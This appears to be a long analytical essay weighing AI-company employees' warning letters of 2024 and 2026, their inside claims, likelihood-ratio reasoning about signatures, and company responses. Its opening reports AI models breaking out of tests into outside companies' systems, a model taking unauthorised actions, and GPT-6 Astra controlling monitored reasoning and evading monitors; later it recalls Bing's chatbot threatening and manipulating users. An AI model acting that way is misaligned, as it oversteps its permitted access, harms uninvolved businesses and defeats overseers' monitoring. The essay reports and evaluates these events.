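In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had made the unreleased prototype less likely to refuse requests, The Decoder reported, so the incident is better evidence of what the model could do than of how a finished product would behave. Anthropic then disclosed incidents of its own, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. By September, Anthropic had separately reported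 four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems, and Meta and Google had confirmed break-ins by theirs. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it was about to release. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Given the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

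OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the extra safeguards, including stricter isolation during development, encrypted copies of the model and closer monitoring. The overview also reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors check, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

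The companies set these thresholds and grade their own models, but the summer's incidents make it hard to dismiss the results as advertising. Those incidents embarrassed the companies and affected businesses that had not agreed to take part in any test.

The incidents also differ from what the September signers seem to have had in mind. The signers mentioned cyberattacks alongside access to biological weapons, which suggests they were thinking of people misusing AI. In the 2026 incidents, no attacker told the models to enter outside systems. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 continued to believe it was in a simulation after seeing evidence to the contrary. Redwood Research, which examined OpenAI's case, thought the models were trying to get a better test score and had no plan beyond that. The Right to Warn signers came closer to describing these incidents when they mentioned the loss of control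 of autonomous systems, but they did not indicate when it might happen.

### Capability and actual harm

By December 2026, nobody had publicly traced a mass-casualty attack, biological or digital, to help from an AI model. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 had called the dangers the bill addressed "entirely theoretical" because there were no real examples of such an event. Their letter, R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, is still correct about mass casualties. But it did not contradict the employees, who had written in August that truly dangerous systems did not exist yet and in September that risks might come soon. Neither of the employees' texts predicted an attack by any particular time.

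Smaller harms have occurred. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few. The companies whose systems the models entered in 2026 had to contain and investigate real intrusions. It is hard to tell how much AI has added to the harm from ordinary cybercrime, because a password stolen by a model looks much the same as one stolen by a person.

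Capability is the fairer test of the September statement, since a risk can be severe before anyone has been hurt. Anthropic activated its biological safeguards about eight months after the statement, and OpenAI reached its Critical cyber rating after almost two years. Both were very soon by Tontchev's standard. The signers were probably right about biological weapons, though the companies acted because they could not rule out the danger, and their safeguards may have kept most of it from reaching the public. The signers were clearly right about what models would be able to do in cyberattacks, though no model is known to have caused a disaster at a power station or a hospital.

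It would have counted against the signers if successive models had stopped improving on tests of biological knowledge, or had still needed an expert's guidance at every step of a cyberattack. It would also have counted against them if companies had found in careful trials that novices did no better with a model than with a search engine, and had removed their safeguards. None of this happened. Even if it had, the signers could have answered that "soon" was not over, because their claim had no end date.

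The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence than it looks, because few people want to cause one and the safeguards may be working. That evidence would be much stronger if highly capable models without safeguards were widely available for years and nobody managed to do serious damage with them.

The personal forecasts of AGI are easier to check, but it is too early to do so. Saunders's three years end in September 2027, and Kokotajlo's forecast runs to the end of that year. Even then, the absence of AGI would not prove a forecaster wrong who gave it a 50% chance. The first forecast in the 2026 comments can be checked in the summer of 2028, when the more pessimistic side of the anonymous Anthropic employee's debate expected AI to be advancing itself beyond human control.

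## Which claims rested on undisclosed inside information

Anyone can compare the September signers' warning about cyberattacks with what models have done since. A claim about events inside a company is harder to check, so a reader has to ask who first reported it and who has confirmed it. The claims in the employees' texts are of four kinds:

- **Public fact.** An outsider could have established it without help from anyone at the company.
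- **Confirmed inside fact.** At first only insiders knew it, but a company, a document or an independent witness has since backed it up.
- **Unconfirmed inside fact.** It still depends on the word of the person who reported it.
- **Informed judgement.** It is an opinion that someone formed partly by working at the company, such as the view that OpenAI can't be trusted.

### The Right to Warn letter

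*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* revealed no secrets. It supported its list of risks with nine references to published statements, and any lawyer could have checked its claims about the limits of whistleblower law. The signers' doubts about special forms of corporate governance were a judgement, which some of them had presumably formed while watching OpenAI's board lose its dispute with Sam Altman.

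The signatories stated one inside fact about themselves, that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside the companies. Vox had largely confirmed this for OpenAI by publishing exit documents that contained such a clause.

The signers' main inside claim was vague. They said AI companies held "substantial non-public information" about their systems and the risks, which is almost certainly true, since any company that tests a product has results it hasn't published. But the signers gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the information was alarming, reassuring or unimportant.

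Casey Newton wrote in Platformer on the day the letter appeared that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed. The only specific complaint he could find was in that day's New York Times, where Kokotajlo described a test of GPT-4 in India, and Microsoft denied it. Newton also thought that people who signed such letters failed to connect their worries to particular products and decisions, and said little about what safe development would look like. He expected readers to see in the letter whatever they already believed about AI safety.

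Newton, who was sympathetic to the signers, replied on their behalf that the agreements they had signed forbade them from saying more. That partly explains the lack of detail. A current employee who described a failed safety test would have risked a lawsuit, and the details might have identified them.

But contracts can't be the whole explanation. Kokotajlo gave the New York Times the India story while still bound by his original confidentiality agreement, so a determined signer could get a damaging fact published. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at either of his employers. The signers were also asking companies to trust their staff with more freedom to speak, and revealing secrets in the letter would have made that harder.

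### The charges in the August letter

Eleven weeks later, Saunders and Kokotajlo were far more specific in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which listed failings at OpenAI and linked most of them to published reports.

| Charge | First detailed public account | What the company said | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity unless they promised not to criticise it | Vox, May 2024 | OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms | Confirmed inside fact |
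| GPT-4 reached users in India in breach of safety procedures | New York Times, June 2024 | Microsoft denied it, then admitted it | Confirmed inside fact |
| Bing's chatbot threatened users and tried to manipulate them | Users and reporters, February 2023 | Microsoft limited the length of conversations | Public fact |
| OpenAI suffered a major security breach | New York Times, July 2024 | OpenAI acknowledged the incident but disputed how serious it was | Confirmed inside fact |
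| OpenAI had "a series of other internal security concerns" | Aschenbrenner's interviews, June 2024 | OpenAI disputed his description of its security | Mostly unconfirmed |
| OpenAI fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns | Aschenbrenner's interviews, June 2024 | OpenAI denied it | Unconfirmed and disputed |
| Prominent safety researchers left, and one said safety had taken second place to products | The researchers' own posts, May 2024 | Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do | The departures are public fact, and the criticism is an informed judgement |

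The charge about exit agreements is the best documented. Saunders and Kokotajlo described terms that OpenAI had presented to them, but the charge doesn't depend on their memory, because Vox published the documents and Altman admitted that the equity provision existed.

The departures were just as easy to verify. The plural "co-founders" in the letter presumably refers to Sutskever and John Schulman, who had left for Anthropic earlier in August. Their resignations don't prove that OpenAI was unsafe, since people leave companies for many reasons. Leike's opinion carries more weight than the number of departures because he gave his reasons publicly and had led the team he was writing about.

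### GPT-4 in India

Part of the India story was public long before any employee spoke about it. On 23 November 2022 a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies he posted were genuine, but they resembled what other users saw when Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot the following February.

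The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus then drew attention to the forum post. Futurism reported that a Microsoft spokesperson seemed to confirm the earlier testing, and The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* added that Microsoft had apparently run tests in Indonesia. According to Semafor, Microsoft said it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". Semafor criticised the company for not revealing at the start the Indian tests or what it had learned from them.

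By early 2023, outsiders could know that Microsoft had tested an erratic chatbot in India, but they did not know that the tests had involved GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, or that a safety board had not approved its use.

Kokotajlo supplied both facts in June 2024, in the New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted, but his knowledge was at least partly second-hand. The article presented the point about GPT-4 as a belief held by some OpenAI employees. Kokotajlo said he "was told" that Microsoft had not obtained approval from the Deployment Safety Board it ran with OpenAI. He added that the board learned of the tests through reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft releasing the chatbot more widely.

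Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this. He said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

Microsoft later withdrew the denial. On 8 August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and a colleague wrote to Altman that Microsoft had first denied the secret testing, then reversed course after a former OpenAI employee's report and press scrutiny (U.S. Senate, 2024). They also referred to "Microsoft's admission" that an early version of GPT-4 had been used before safety approval. They cited the same New York Times article that the NZ Herald had reprinted, so the Times probably updated it after the Herald copied the first version.

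Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed the test only after The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. Microsoft may have repeated its confirmation then, but the senator's letter shows that it first confirmed the test at least 20 months earlier. When Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to California's leaders, they were therefore repeating something Microsoft had already conceded.

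Others have since supported the story. Windows Central relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft ran the test without the joint board's approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarised a book excerpt by Keach Hagey, a Journal reporter, containing the same claim. Both probably go back to Hagey's reporting, so they count as one source. The New Yorker conducted more than 100 interviews and used internal documents. It quoted Jacob Hilton, a Right to Warn signer, who said the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

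The strongest witness after Microsoft is Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee who is not among the named signers of the Right to Warn letter. Elon Musk's lawyers called her in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Piedmont Exedra reported. She testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Musk runs a rival company, xAI, and had an interest in damaging OpenAI, but some of her testimony favored OpenAI. She said that the model had not posed a huge risk, and conceded under questioning that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. The evaluation mattered to her because she wanted OpenAI to set firm precedents before its technology became more powerful.

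### Who broke the rules in India

Saunders and Kokotajlo were right about the test but less fair about who was responsible. They wrote that GPT-4 "was deployed prematurely in India in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures" but left out that Microsoft deployed it. According to Madhyamam's summary of The New Yorker, Microsoft went ahead with the test although OpenAI had reportedly advised against it.

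According to Microsoft, the safety board is a joint body with OpenAI, and the two companies established its processes in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release or later deployment. This makes it hard to argue that no rule existed at the time of the test in late 2022.

OpenAI can still be blamed for how it reacted. Kokotajlo and Hilton both said that little happened once people there found out about the test, and OpenAI's own directors seem to have heard about it by accident. Tasha McCauley, who was on the board that later dismissed Altman, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* presents his silence as one of several reasons the directors stopped trusting him. In another instance, he told them that the joint safety committee had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Helen Toner later discovered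 that it had approved only one.

It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the India test when he met the board. Madhyamam also reports that nobody had told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time, and if so he could hardly have mentioned it. He does seem to have misdescribed the safety board's requirements on a separate occasion. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports sworn testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board's review, and that he was not telling the truth. Her testimony concerns a different model, so it doesn't confirm the India charge, but it makes a general complaint about bypassed reviews more believable.

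### The Bing chatbot

Saunders and Kokotajlo needed no inside knowledge to make their accusation about Bing. In February 2023, users published conversations in which the chatbot threatened them, and New York Times reporter Kevin Roose described a disturbing exchange with it. The August letter links to that newspaper's coverage and to an article in TIME.

The inside information that emerged about Bing's launch helps OpenAI. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relayed a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of releasing a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote accurately that OpenAI "provided technology" to the chatbot, but they left out this public report, which weakened their case.

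OpenAI still bore some responsibility despite its warning, because it had helped set up a safety board to review such launches. But the episode is better evidence that OpenAI couldn't or wouldn't restrain its largest partner than that OpenAI itself was reckless.

### The security breach

The August letter's mention of the breach links to a New York Times report of 4 July 2024, which relied on two unnamed people. According to the report, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of the company's technology from a staff discussion forum, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the police, because it believed that the hacker was a private individual and that no customer data had been stolen.

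Saunders and Kokotajlo contrasted the breach with OpenAI's claim to have "strict internal security controls". That phrase evidently comes from Altman's written Senate testimony of 16 May 2023, which they also linked to. He was reassuring senators about security a few weeks after OpenAI had told its employees about the breach. A company can have strict controls and still be hacked, but the senators would probably have wanted to know about the breach.

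OpenAI confirmed the breach by responding to the report, though it disputed how much the incident revealed about its security. The "series of other internal security concerns" is harder to assess because Saunders and Kokotajlo did not list them. Saunders gave one example to the Senate on 17 September, testifying that for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, weaknesses in its systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He was well placed to know this as an engineer there, but the claim still rests on his word.

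Similar complaints surfaced two years later with better documentation. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported on emails in which staff worried that the company was not properly securing its newest models or monitoring them during testing. The emails are valuable evidence because staff wrote them at the time, before there was a public dispute. But they concern later models and can't show what OpenAI's security was like in 2023.

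### The firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner

The colleague in the August letter was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said OpenAI had fired him in April 2024 because he sent the board a memo about its weak security. Saunders and Kokotajlo stated as fact that OpenAI had fired him "in part for raising concerns about security practices". They linked to a Business Insider article about an interview he had given. thezvi summarised the same interview, so Aschenbrenner is the only source for both accounts.

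It isn't clear how either letter writer would have known more. Saunders had left OpenAI in February, two months before the firing, and Kokotajlo resigned in the month it happened. They may have heard about it from former colleagues, but they didn't say so.

Aschenbrenner said OpenAI's official reasons for firing him included more than sharing a planning document with outside researchers. By his account, the company also said he had been unforthcoming during its investigation because he could not remember who had received the document, and it objected that he had discussed AI policy with outsiders. He said such conversations were normal at OpenAI. He also said the company had questioned him before the firing about his views on security and his team's loyalty.

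OpenAI fired him just before nearly $1 million of equity was due to vest. It offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents, and he refused. He is probably sincere, since he turned down that much money to remain free to speak, but he could still be wrong about why he was fired.

In the New York Times report on the breach, OpenAI denied that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised led to his departure. Saunders and Kokotajlo linked to that report in the same passage, so they had good reason to know about the denial, but they did not mention it. They should have written that Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had fired him for raising those concerns.

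The dates also conflict. Aschenbrenner said a major security incident after he wrote the memo prompted him to send it to the board. OpenAI said it had dealt with the 2023 breach and informed the board before he joined the company. Either there were two incidents, in which case the public knows almost nothing about the later one, or one side has the order wrong.

### One source cited many times

The India charge shows how easily one witness can look like several. Kokotajlo told the New York Times what he had heard from colleagues, and the newspaper reported it. He and Saunders then included the charge in the August letter with a link to the newspaper, so the link led back to Kokotajlo's own account rather than to independent support.

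He and Saunders had a good reason to use links, since they were still bound by confidentiality agreements and OpenAI would have found it harder to sue them for repeating what anyone could read in a newspaper. Links also let readers check most of the charges. But a published report is not independent confirmation if the person citing it was its source.

Warren and her colleague cited the same article in at least eight footnotes of their letter to Altman, but they misread part of it. They wrote that a group of current and former employees had published an open letter announcing they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The Right to Warn letter contains no such sentence. The words come from an email in which Kokotajlo told his team why he was resigning.

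Kokotajlo's other claims in that article have had less support. He said he told Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", that Altman claimed to agree, and that little changed. Perhaps only the two of them know what they said. He also said that the company's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. Testing that judgement would require a record of OpenAI's launch decisions.

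Hilton is a second witness on India even though he and Kokotajlo signed the same letter, because two signers can know different things. But counting their joint signature, Kokotajlo's interview and each article based on that interview as separate evidence would be a mistake.

### Conduct, capabilities and dates

Every inside fact in the August letter concerns the behavior of OpenAI or Microsoft, which between them wrote restrictive contracts, skipped a review, kept quiet about a breach and, if Aschenbrenner is right, fired a critic. Saunders and Kokotajlo did not reveal what any unreleased model could do or when OpenAI expected to build AGI. The test in India comes closest to an exception, because GPT-4 was unreleased when Microsoft tested it there. But Saunders and Kokotajlo objected to the missing approval, and by August 2024 GPT-4 had been on sale for more than a year.

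The September statement is a few sentences long and contains only the signers' opinions, with no facts about any company. Some signers had tested models themselves, which informed their view that testing was feasible, but they did not describe those tests.

In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the board of an AI breakthrough shortly before it dismissed Altman. Warren and her colleague cited that report, but Saunders and Kokotajlo did not mention it.

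The signers' interviews contain one partial exception. After estimating how soon something catastrophically dangerous might arrive, Saunders added that many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. This is inside information, but it describes employees' beliefs about timing rather than a result they had seen. His Senate testimony relied on o1, which OpenAI announced publicly after he left. Kokotajlo had forecast AI progress for OpenAI, so internal information may have influenced his prediction of AGI by 2027, but the reason he gave was how quickly AI was improving.

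The signers may have limited their claims to company conduct for several reasons. Test results from an unreleased model are more likely to be trade secrets than an account of a skipped meeting, and publishing them could help a competitor or an attacker. Saunders and Kokotajlo had also been away from OpenAI for months, so they might not have known about its latest models. They may also have had nothing dramatic to reveal. Kokotajlo said in June that public information was enough to understand the dangers of AGI, which suggests that his case didn't depend on an alarming secret.

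The 2026 statement differs from the 2024 texts because its sentence about automated AI research is a claim about both capability and timing. Some signers, such as Nicholas Joseph of Anthropic, also added details about their own work. The 2024 texts lacked inside facts of this kind. The signers' employers had little reason to object, though, because company leaders had already talked publicly about automating research, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

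## What an employee's signature is evidence of

Outsiders could check only a few of the employees' claims, but they can still learn something from the signatures. They have to ask how likely the same letter would have been if the company had nothing to hide.

### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is useless because it is equally likely either way.

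Suppose that 20 of 100 AI companies hide a serious risk from the public. A reader who knows nothing else about a particular company should start with a 20% chance that it is one of the 20, which statisticians call the prior. Now suppose that staff at 12 of those 20 companies publish a warning letter. How a letter should change the reader's estimate depends on how many of the other 80 companies also have staff who publish one.

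| | Harmless companies rarely produce letters | Harmless companies often produce letters |
|---|---|---|
| Letters from the 20 companies hiding a risk | 12 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Letters from the 80 harmless companies | 16 (20%) | 40 (50%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.2 |
| Chance that a company with a letter is hiding a risk | 12 out of 28, about 43% | 12 out of 52, about 23% |

The letter more than doubles the chance that the company is guilty in one case and barely changes it in the other. Staff at the 20 guilty companies behave identically in both cases, so the difference comes from how often staff at harmless companies sign. They might sign because they distrust their managers or because their friends have signed, and the more readily they do so, the weaker the letter is as evidence of guilt.

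Nobody knows the real percentages, so a reader can't calculate an answer for OpenAI. But the reader can usually tell whether a particular fact about a letter or its signers should raise or lower the ratio.

### Coxon's resignation and the cost of speaking

Jacob Coxon trained models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and wrote on X that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030. Anthropic's shares vest only after six months. Axios' *Scoop* reported that he left after four, and TechSpot wrote that he had joined only in July. On either account he gave up all his Anthropic shares, though he kept those in OpenAI.

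A cost like this raises the ratio because it discourages people who don't mean what they say. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) thought the sacrifice protected Coxon from the charge that he stood to make millions from the company he was criticising. Kokotajlo had risked more in 2024, because the $1.7 million he was prepared to lose was equity he had already earned.

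But people also give up money for mistaken beliefs, so the cost is better evidence that Coxon was sincere than that he was right. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that the race would make companies cut corners later. He had not seen an alarming breakthrough either, according to *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, The Bhutanese's reprint of his TIME interview. He left because progress was speeding up and, in his view, was not under control. His resignation therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that Anthropic was hiding a particular danger.

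It is better evidence for Coxon's claim, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but "express fear privately". Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Lichtenberg reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two more Anthropic safety researchers backed Coxon's account. Hubinger and these two researchers still worked at Anthropic, and each could speak with authority about his own beliefs.

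### Signers who were already worried

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build AGI, objected that Coxon had been afraid of AI before he worked on it. He wrote in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had received a scholarship in 2022 from a foundation that funds effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. Goertzel admitted that the exact amount of the scholarship was "online gossip". He also suspected that Coxon had timed his resignation for maximum effect, but offered little evidence.

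If Coxon would have resigned with the same warning whatever he found inside the companies, his resignation is not evidence about them. The same objection applies to many of the 2024 signers, since people often join safety teams because they are worried about AI risk. Saunders and Kokotajlo said they had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe.

Goertzel is right that Coxon's history matters, but the evidence still counts. A worried person who finds a company better run than he feared has a reason to stay, or at least to complain less. Neel Nanda signed the Right to Warn letter while saying he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Saunders accused OpenAI of serious failings in 2024, yet akrolsmir's copy of the 2026 list lists him as working at Anthropic. Both men were worried about AI in general but evidently still distinguished between companies. Selection also works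 in the other direction, because some of the people most frightened of AI presumably never apply for these jobs.

### What a signer could have seen

Suppose a company runs a secret test and the result is alarming. A recruiter who never hears about the test is as likely to sign a letter as she would have been after a reassuring result, so her signature has a likelihood ratio of 1. The person who ran the test might sign only if the result was bad, so his signature could have a very high ratio.

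At least a dozen people on the 2026 list gave job titles in sales or recruiting. The list also includes a lawyer, a labour economist and a content producer, and many signers gave no title. The most common title at Anthropic and OpenAI, "Member of Technical Staff", doesn't show much about a signer's work, because it covers both people who train models and people who build phone apps. Coxon's work on training would have shown him how fast the models were improving, but he presumably knew less about the safeguards that other teams were testing.

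The objection that sales and operations staff have no special knowledge of the models is mostly right, but it barely weakens the 2026 statement. The statement's main factual claim was that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and the signers included chief scientists and the head of pretraining at Anthropic, who were in a position to know. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also said that staff at the big companies work with models the public hasn't seen. A salesperson's signature is still some evidence of how far the worry had spread, especially since slower development could cost that person commission.

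### Whether the signers were independent

If one person signs a letter because a trusted colleague did, the second signature adds almost no evidence. Signatures add much more when people decide independently. In the invented example, if each signature had a ratio of 3 and the signers had made up their minds independently, two signatures would raise the chance of a hidden risk from 20% to 69%, and thirteen would raise the odds to about 400,000 to 1. The Right to Warn letter doesn't justify that much confidence, because eleven of its 13 signers had worked at the same company, and some of them had presumably discussed their worries with one another for years.

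The 2026 signers came from rival companies, so one company's culture can't explain their agreement. But they were not independent of their employers. Axios reported Altman as saying that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. About 190 people signed between the first day and 2 August, when they could already see that their chief scientists had signed.

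Lichtenberg described research on information cascades, in which people stop relying on their own judgement and copy the group because so many others seem to agree. Audiences can do the same. About 1 million people saw a warning from Mrinank Sharma, who had resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Coxon's similar post reached more than 100 million within days, although Coxon did not have a hundred times as much evidence.

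### Why people sign

In an earlier open letter, published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signers why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed 143 signers, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

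Almost none of these signers had much hope of a pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read the whole text. They signed because they wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. One signer thought the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious.

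Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged that their sample was small and biased. Many of the people they quoted were academics, who had less to lose by signing than an AI company's employees. But the study is a good reason not to assume that a signer believes every sentence in the letter.

The comments on the 2026 statement suggest the same, although that text was much shorter and left less to disagree with. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need an indefinite ban on AI development, while his colleague Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, called his own signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he feared that companies would capture their regulators. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed to help create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He meant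 his signature partly to change what other people thought was possible, which is a good reason to sign but has little to do with reporting what he had seen.

A vague text makes this problem worse. If almost anyone who works in AI could agree with it, staff at harmless companies will sign nearly as often as staff at dangerous ones, and the ratio of the two signing rates falls towards 1. thezvi thought the organisers of the 2026 statement were right to be ambiguous because it won them more signatures, but the ambiguity also made each signature less informative.

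Coxon's post had the same weakness. Ian Krietzberg, a reporter quoted by Forlini, said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle because he revealed nothing about the companies that wasn't already public. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring warnings, but conceded that a post without them might make it easier for other researchers to speak. Readers can eventually check a specific charge, such as the one about GPT-4 in India, and then no longer need to rely on who signed.

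### Anonymous signers

Six of the 13 signers of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* were anonymous, including all those who worked at OpenAI at the time. A smaller share of the 2026 statement's first-day signers were anonymous (267 of 1,134, or about 24%), though a few others used a pseudonym or a single name.

An anonymous signature is usually weaker evidence than a named one. Readers can't tell what the signer's job was, and they have to trust the organisers that the signer worked at the company. The signer also risks less by staying anonymous. But the choice to be anonymous can be evidence about something other than AI. In 2024, the hidden names supported the signers' complaint about retaliation.

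The pattern in 2026 is similar but weaker. About a third of Google's signers were anonymous, compared with a little over a fifth at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that had endorsed the statement. Google's staff may have been less sure that their employer would approve.

### What the silence of the rest shows

thezvi reproduced the counts behind Andrew Trask's percentages, which date from the evening of 28 July.

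| Company | Share who signed | Signatures counted | Staff according to LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

Both the staff totals and the signature counts are rough. People enter their own employers on LinkedIn, so its totals can include people who have left and miss people without a profile. The totals also cover every kind of job, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which would count someone at "The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic" twice. His figure for Google DeepMind is the least reliable. The 199 signatures came from all over Google, including its cloud business, but he divided them by a staff total far smaller than Google's. The share at Google DeepMind was probably below 1.9%.

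Anthropic's chief executive had signed the statement and the company supported it, so few of its staff can have been afraid to sign, yet more than 90% had not. Some may have disagreed, but others probably hadn't seen the statement, hadn't got round to signing or didn't think open letters achieve much. thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people. If most staff don't sign even when it is safe, the lack of a signature can't be taken as disagreement with the text.

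Not signing is still some evidence of what employees think. The vast majority of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit within days of the board dismissing Altman in 2023, so staff at these companies can act together quickly when they care enough. They evidently did not feel as strongly about pacing AI, which, unlike Altman's return, might have reduced the value of their shares.

The absence of a letter is also evidence if employees are free to write one. In the first version of the invented example, 8 of the 20 companies hiding a risk and 64 of the 80 harmless ones produce no letter. A reader who sees no letter should lower the chance of a hidden risk from 20% to about 11%. But if contracts stop people at all 100 companies from speaking, the chance stays at 20%. Before May 2024, outsiders who were reassured by the silence of OpenAI's former staff mistakenly assumed those people were free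 to speak, because they didn't know about the exit agreements.

### The objection that warnings are marketing

Many critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to make the products seem powerful. Olson (2026) calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), said "unsubstantiated claims of power" distract people from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

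This explanation fits warnings from executives best, because executives gain if customers and investors are impressed. It also applies to some extent to the 2026 statement. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the statement implied that their models might soon do the work of their own researchers. A company might well endorse such a text even if it had no unusual danger to report. But investors don't usually want to hear that a company may need to slow down, and the signers were asking the government to help make a slowdown possible.

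Marketing is a poor explanation for the 2024 letters. OpenAI gained nothing when its former employees accused it of silencing staff and breaking its own safety rules, and it opposed the bill they supported. Coxon still owned OpenAI shares, but accusing the company of "gambling with our lives" was unlikely to raise their price.

Bender's point about distraction is harder to dismiss, because a sincere warning about extinction can take attention away from exploited workers as easily as a cynical one.

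## How the AI companies responded

OpenAI answered the first two employee letters defensively, then endorsed the 2026 statement. Anthropic said little about the earlier texts but also endorsed the 2026 statement. Google and Meta have hardly commented on any of these texts. The Right to Warn signers made four specific demands, which makes the companies' conduct easier to compare than their words. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely met the demand about non-disparagement agreements and partly met two others. Neither company is known to have made a general promise to protect employees who publish confidential information after other channels fail.

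### Replies to the letters of 2024

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said in June 2024 that the company was "proud of our track record" on capable and safe AI. She agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said OpenAI would keep talking to governments and civil society. According to AIWI, she also pointed to the Integrity Line, a 24-hour hotline for anonymous concerns, and to the board's new Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI had set up both before the letter appeared, and her statement took no position on the signers' demands.

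Daniel Ziegler, one of the letter's organisers, told CNN it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments. His reply was fair, because outsiders could not read the policy behind OpenAI's hotline in June 2024, and a hotline is useful only if callers trust the people who answer it.

Google did not respond to reporters, although one signer worked at Google DeepMind and another had worked there previously. Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the letter formally. It had begun removing its own non-disparagement terms three days before the letter, so the removal can't have been a reply. Meta employed none of the named signers and had less reason to comment.

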